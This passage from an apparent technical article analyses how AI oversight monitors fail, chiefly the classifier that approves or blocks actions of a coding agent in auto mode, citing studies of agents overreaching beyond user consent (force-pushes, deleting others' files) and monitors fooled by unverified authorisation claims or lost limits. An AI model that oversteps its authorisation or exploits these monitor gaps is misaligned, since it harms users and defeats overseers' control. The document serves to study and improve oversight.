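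Much of what looks like an overly strict threshold in these figures came from missing information about the reviews. In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseers said they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When Chen and colleagues labelled each review with its restaurant, this reason disappeared and the odds of a false alarm fell by about two thirds. The explanations are only the overseers' own accounts, but the labelling experiment supports them. Even with the labels, three of the five overseers rejected more correct recommendations as the assistant's account grew longer.

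Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that when an animal chooses between two responses, a shift in its choices can come from biased perception or a biased decision. In most of these tasks, the choices alone can't show which one caused it.

The designer can still calculate these measures for each stage separately. For perception, a hit is a record that reports an inserted fault, and a false alarm is a record that reports the same fault in the clean run. For judgment, a hit is the rejection of a verified record that describes a violation, and a false alarm is the rejection of a verified record that doesn't.

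### Combining the stage scores

Scores from the two stages can predict how often the whole overseer will catch a fault. Let *r* be the chance that the record reports the deciding fact, *a* the chance that the overseer rejects the run when the fact is recorded, and *b* the chance that it rejects the run when the fact isn't recorded. The overall detection rate is:

D = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

Suppose the record includes the fact 80% of the time, and the overseer rejects 90% of failed runs when the fact is recorded and 5% when it isn't. Then D = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%. The designer can compare two repairs:

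| Repair | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Judgment always rejects when the fact is recorded | 81% |
| The record always includes the fact | 90% |

Repairing perception helps more here than repairing judgment. Of every 100 failed runs, the overseer misses 27. In 19 of those, it didn't record what was wrong, and in the other 8, it recorded the problem but approved the run anyway. One of the 73 catches was also made for the wrong reason, since the overseer rejected the run without having recorded what was wrong with it.

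For small improvements, the gains from the two stages are closer. Raising *r* by one percentage point adds *a* − *b*, or 0.85 points, to the detection rate. Raising *a* by one point adds *r*, or 0.80 points. If clarifying the policy costs much less than improving the log reader, it may be better to do that first, even though perfect perception would raise the detection rate more than perfect judgment would.

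False alarms need a separate calculation. Suppose the record wrongly shows the fault in 3% of acceptable runs, and the overseer rejects runs at the same rates as before. The false-alarm rate is 0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 7.6%. Nearly two thirds of these false alarms happen when the record correctly shows no fault. In this example, the designer would have to improve perception to catch more failures, but would have to improve judgment to prevent most of the false alarms.

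### Why the whole overseer still needs a test

The formula assumes that a fault's chance of reaching the record is independent of how hard it is to judge. As with errors across subquestions, this independence can fail. Suppose half of all faults are obvious and always reach the record, while the other half are subtle and reach it 60% of the time, so the average is still 80%. If the overseer rejects every recorded obvious fault but only 80% of recorded subtle ones, the real detection rate is 75%. If those two rejection rates are swapped, it is 71%. The formula predicts 73% in both cases because the stage averages are the same.

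The overseer may also judge its own records differently from verified ones, which may be shorter and clearer. If it normally gives a verdict in one step, asking it to write a record may make it notice more than it would in normal use.

Some failures appear only when the overseer does the whole job. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which judges had called a run safe. In 9 of them, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the agent had reported a value contradicting the patient's record. These judges could have passed a test of whether they noticed the contradiction, and they might also have passed a judgment test with a direct question about a misreported value.

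Inserted faults can also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 refund requests itself, and a rule-based check found faults in 13 of the runs, all of them early stops. The judge that checked every step flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 inserted early stops. The 7 it missed ended with replies that sounded as if the request had been resolved, unlike any of the inserted faults.

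The final test should run the complete overseer on whole trajectories, including natural failures, with the prompts and evidence it will have in use. If most of the runs it will see in use are acceptable, most of the test runs should be too. Ghafouri estimates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did.

The designer should save the record and verdict for every run and compare the measured detection rate with the one the formula predicts. If the prediction is 73% but the overseer catches only 60%, the designer can use the saved records to look for the cause. If the records include the deciding fact less often than in the perception test, the inserted faults were probably too easy to see. If they include it just as often but the overseer approves more of those runs, the designer can give the overseer verified versions of the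 same records and see whether the verdicts change.

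## How one deployed classifier approves a coding agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model, a classifier, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. This mode became the default on most subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic has described how the classifier works and published error rates, and outside researchers have tested it. Its instructions separate working out what an action does from deciding what to allow, so we can see roughly where each stage fails.

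### Which actions reach the classifier

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows reading and searching, which change nothing, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later. Users can also approve narrow types of command in advance, such as running a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broader approvals, such as one for every Python script, because they would allow almost any action. The classifier reviews everything else, including other shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

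A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. Each pass has to both perceive and judge, so the two passes don't separate perception from judgment.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

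### Instructions for reading and rules for deciding

The fixed part of the classifier's instructions covers interpretation. It requires the classifier to judge a command by its effects rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate what the script does. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission.

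The editable part lists what to block, what exceptions to make, and which code repositories, websites and storage to trust. Changing these rules can reverse a verdict even if the classifier interprets the action the same way. In March 2026, the default rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode now allows this by default.

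The two parts don't completely separate facts from rules. For example, the list of trusted storage records which storage belongs to the company. If an entry is missing, the classifier may block an upload to the company's own storage. The designer would only need to add the missing fact, because the rule against sending data outside the company would still be right.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, on real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

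| Test set | Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Missed failures | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Missed failures | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. Such errors accounted for about 60% of the final misses on the overreaching actions.

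The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions, a rate of 17% with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval accounts only for chance variation. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged whether the user had consented to an action, rather than how dangerous the action was. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. The classifier took this as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server, although the user hadn't mentioned one. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as approval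 for the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

### Actions it never saw and actions it misjudged

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests, most of them vague about what the agent should change. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similar jobs the agent had to leave alone. The researchers had decided in advance which jobs, files or services each request covered.

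The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, or 81%. These missed failures have two different causes:

| | Overreaching actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Never reached the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) |
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70%) |

Changing the classifier's instructions could not have caught the first group, because actions of that kind skip the classifier by design. If the classifier had judged every action it reviewed perfectly, auto mode would still have missed 36% of the overreaching actions. If it had instead reviewed all of them at its existing miss rate, auto mode would have missed 70%. On these tasks, better verdicts would therefore help more than wider coverage. The classifier also wrongly flagged 22 of the 69 permitted actions it reviewed.

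These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used simulated systems and only one agent model. A language model labelled the actions, and its labels matched a person's on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

### Is consent a fact in the transcript?

Identifying what the user wrote is a matter of perception. Whether "Clean up the PR" covers a force-push is harder to classify as perception or judgment, because a cautious manager and a relaxed one could disagree about the same words. The user's message is both evidence of what was said and part of the standard for judging the agent's actions, since it limits what the agent may do.

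An investigator could start by asking the classifier to quote the words that permit the action. If it quotes something the user never wrote, or overlooks a plain refusal, it has misread the transcript. If it quotes the right words, the investigator can add an explicit limit to the user's message and have the classifier judge the same action again. If it now blocks the action, it can apply a clear limit, and the original error came from how it interpreted what the user left unstated. People could also judge the original transcript. If they can't agree on what the user authorised, the agent should have asked the user.

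Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested explicit limits with three products, using Ji and colleagues' tasks. They recorded the agents' actions, added one sentence to the user's request, and had each product's checker judge the same actions again. For a clean-up task, the sentence allowed the agent to delete only files from the development area that belonged to a user called Alex and to one part of the software.

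| Product | Missed failures, before and after | False alarms, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's miss rates are based on only 24 actions, and its verdicts vary by chance. In three runs with the original requests, it missed 10, 13 and 16 of those actions. With the added sentence it missed 2, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

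Of the 143 overreaching actions in the study, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Many of the errors that looked like bad judgment in the earlier stress test therefore probably came from an incomplete standard, and a careful person with the same transcript might have made them too. The added sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but limits that real users write may not be.

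Extra facts helped only once the limits were clear. Yang and colleagues also ran a common checking procedure with ten model settings:

| What the checkers received | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| The request and the agent's commands | 58% | 9% |
| Also the output of earlier commands | 62% | 2% |

The output might show that a file belongs to someone else, but this matters only if the user limited the task to their own files.

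Anthropic's misses are easier to classify. The classifier had the user's words, and under its instructions a broad request doesn't authorise whatever the agent chooses to do in response. If it read "Clean up the PR" correctly and still allowed a force-push, it misapplied the standard. Anthropic's current documentation makes the rule more specific. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. People who disagree about force-pushes can still agree on whether a message names the branch, so this rule turns much of the question of consent into one of perception. It will also sometimes block a user who thought the request was clear enough.

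An overseer can detect that the user has not authorised an action and still approve it. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action separately from how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of 84 overreaching actions a low authorisation rating but approved 16 of them. In nearly all of those 16, its explanation mentioned that the effects were small, limited or reversible. The separate ratings make the fault easy to locate, because they show that the checker detected the lack of authorisation but let low risk outweigh it.

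A record of consent should also state where the consent came from. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu gave monitoring models summaries that included a claim that someone had authorised a risky action. Removing a note that nobody had verified the claim raised the approval rate from 5% to 60% for one model and from 9% to 98% for another.

The source of an instruction matters in auto mode because the classifier gives a lot of weight to the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, reports that auto mode allowed every call the researchers presented when the user's input contained the instruction to make it. When one Claude agent hands work to another, the second agent receives its instructions as if they were a user's message, so everything in them looks authorised. Claude Code therefore has the classifier review the task before the second agent starts, while the classifier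 can still compare it with the user's request.

### What the narrow input costs

Anthropic chose to show the classifier only the agent's commands and the user's messages after testing it with more and less information. Adding the agent's prose and command output made it worse at judging the overreaching actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's own framing more influence. With the commands alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic accepted that, with the chosen inputs, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail such as a job number.

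Yang and colleagues' results suggest how much missing context can matter. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier listing. Even when the limits were stated, the common procedure missed 60% of the overreaching cancellations without the listing and 4% with it.

A command can also have effects that its text doesn't reveal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever instructions a project's Makefile contains. In one project it deletes temporary build files, and in another it deletes the source code. The researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also destroyed a file, and gave each task a twin with a harmless tool. They then ran Claude Code with auto mode's classifier and with an approver of their own:

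| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Approver that saw the command's effects | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Wu and colleagues' approver first ran each command in a sandbox, read a short report of what had changed, and restored the earlier state if it blocked the command. Both approvers used the same OpenAI model, so the first row may not match auto mode's results with its usual Claude model. The comparison still shows that much of the harm came from missing evidence. In a separate setup, the new approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without a report of effects and 1.0% with one. The method can't undo effects outside the sandbox, such as a sent email, so they turned off network access.

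Anthropic has given the classifier some additional facts, but not everything the agent reads. The classifier now receives the state of a code repository and whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic made these and other changes. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had also added rules about sharing data, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional facts and how much from clearer rules.

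Some of the current rules account for what the classifier can't see. If the agent tries to force-delete a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the conversation doesn't show the variable's value, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path. Another rule blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. This rule could stop the Heron agent from deleting /shared/heron-cache even if the classifier didn't know who owned the files, but it could also stop the agent from deleting /heron/tmp, which it is permitted to do.

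Limits on consent can also be lost. If a user says "don't push", the classifier checks the conversation for that message each time it reviews an action. Claude Code shortens long conversations, and if it drops the message, the classifier can no longer apply the limit. Anthropic recommends putting firm limits in the settings instead.

### Comparing the classifier with people

In the August 2026 experiment, paid testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (14%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so having them review its approvals would have added little protection.

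The experiment provides less evidence about the classifier's main weakness. The commands were clearly dangerous, so an overseer mostly had to recognise the danger, which the classifier had usually done even in the misses from March. The published comparison also gives no false-alarm rates, and an overseer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how severe any harm was and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that harm users had asked for could be left out of the count. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it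 is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.
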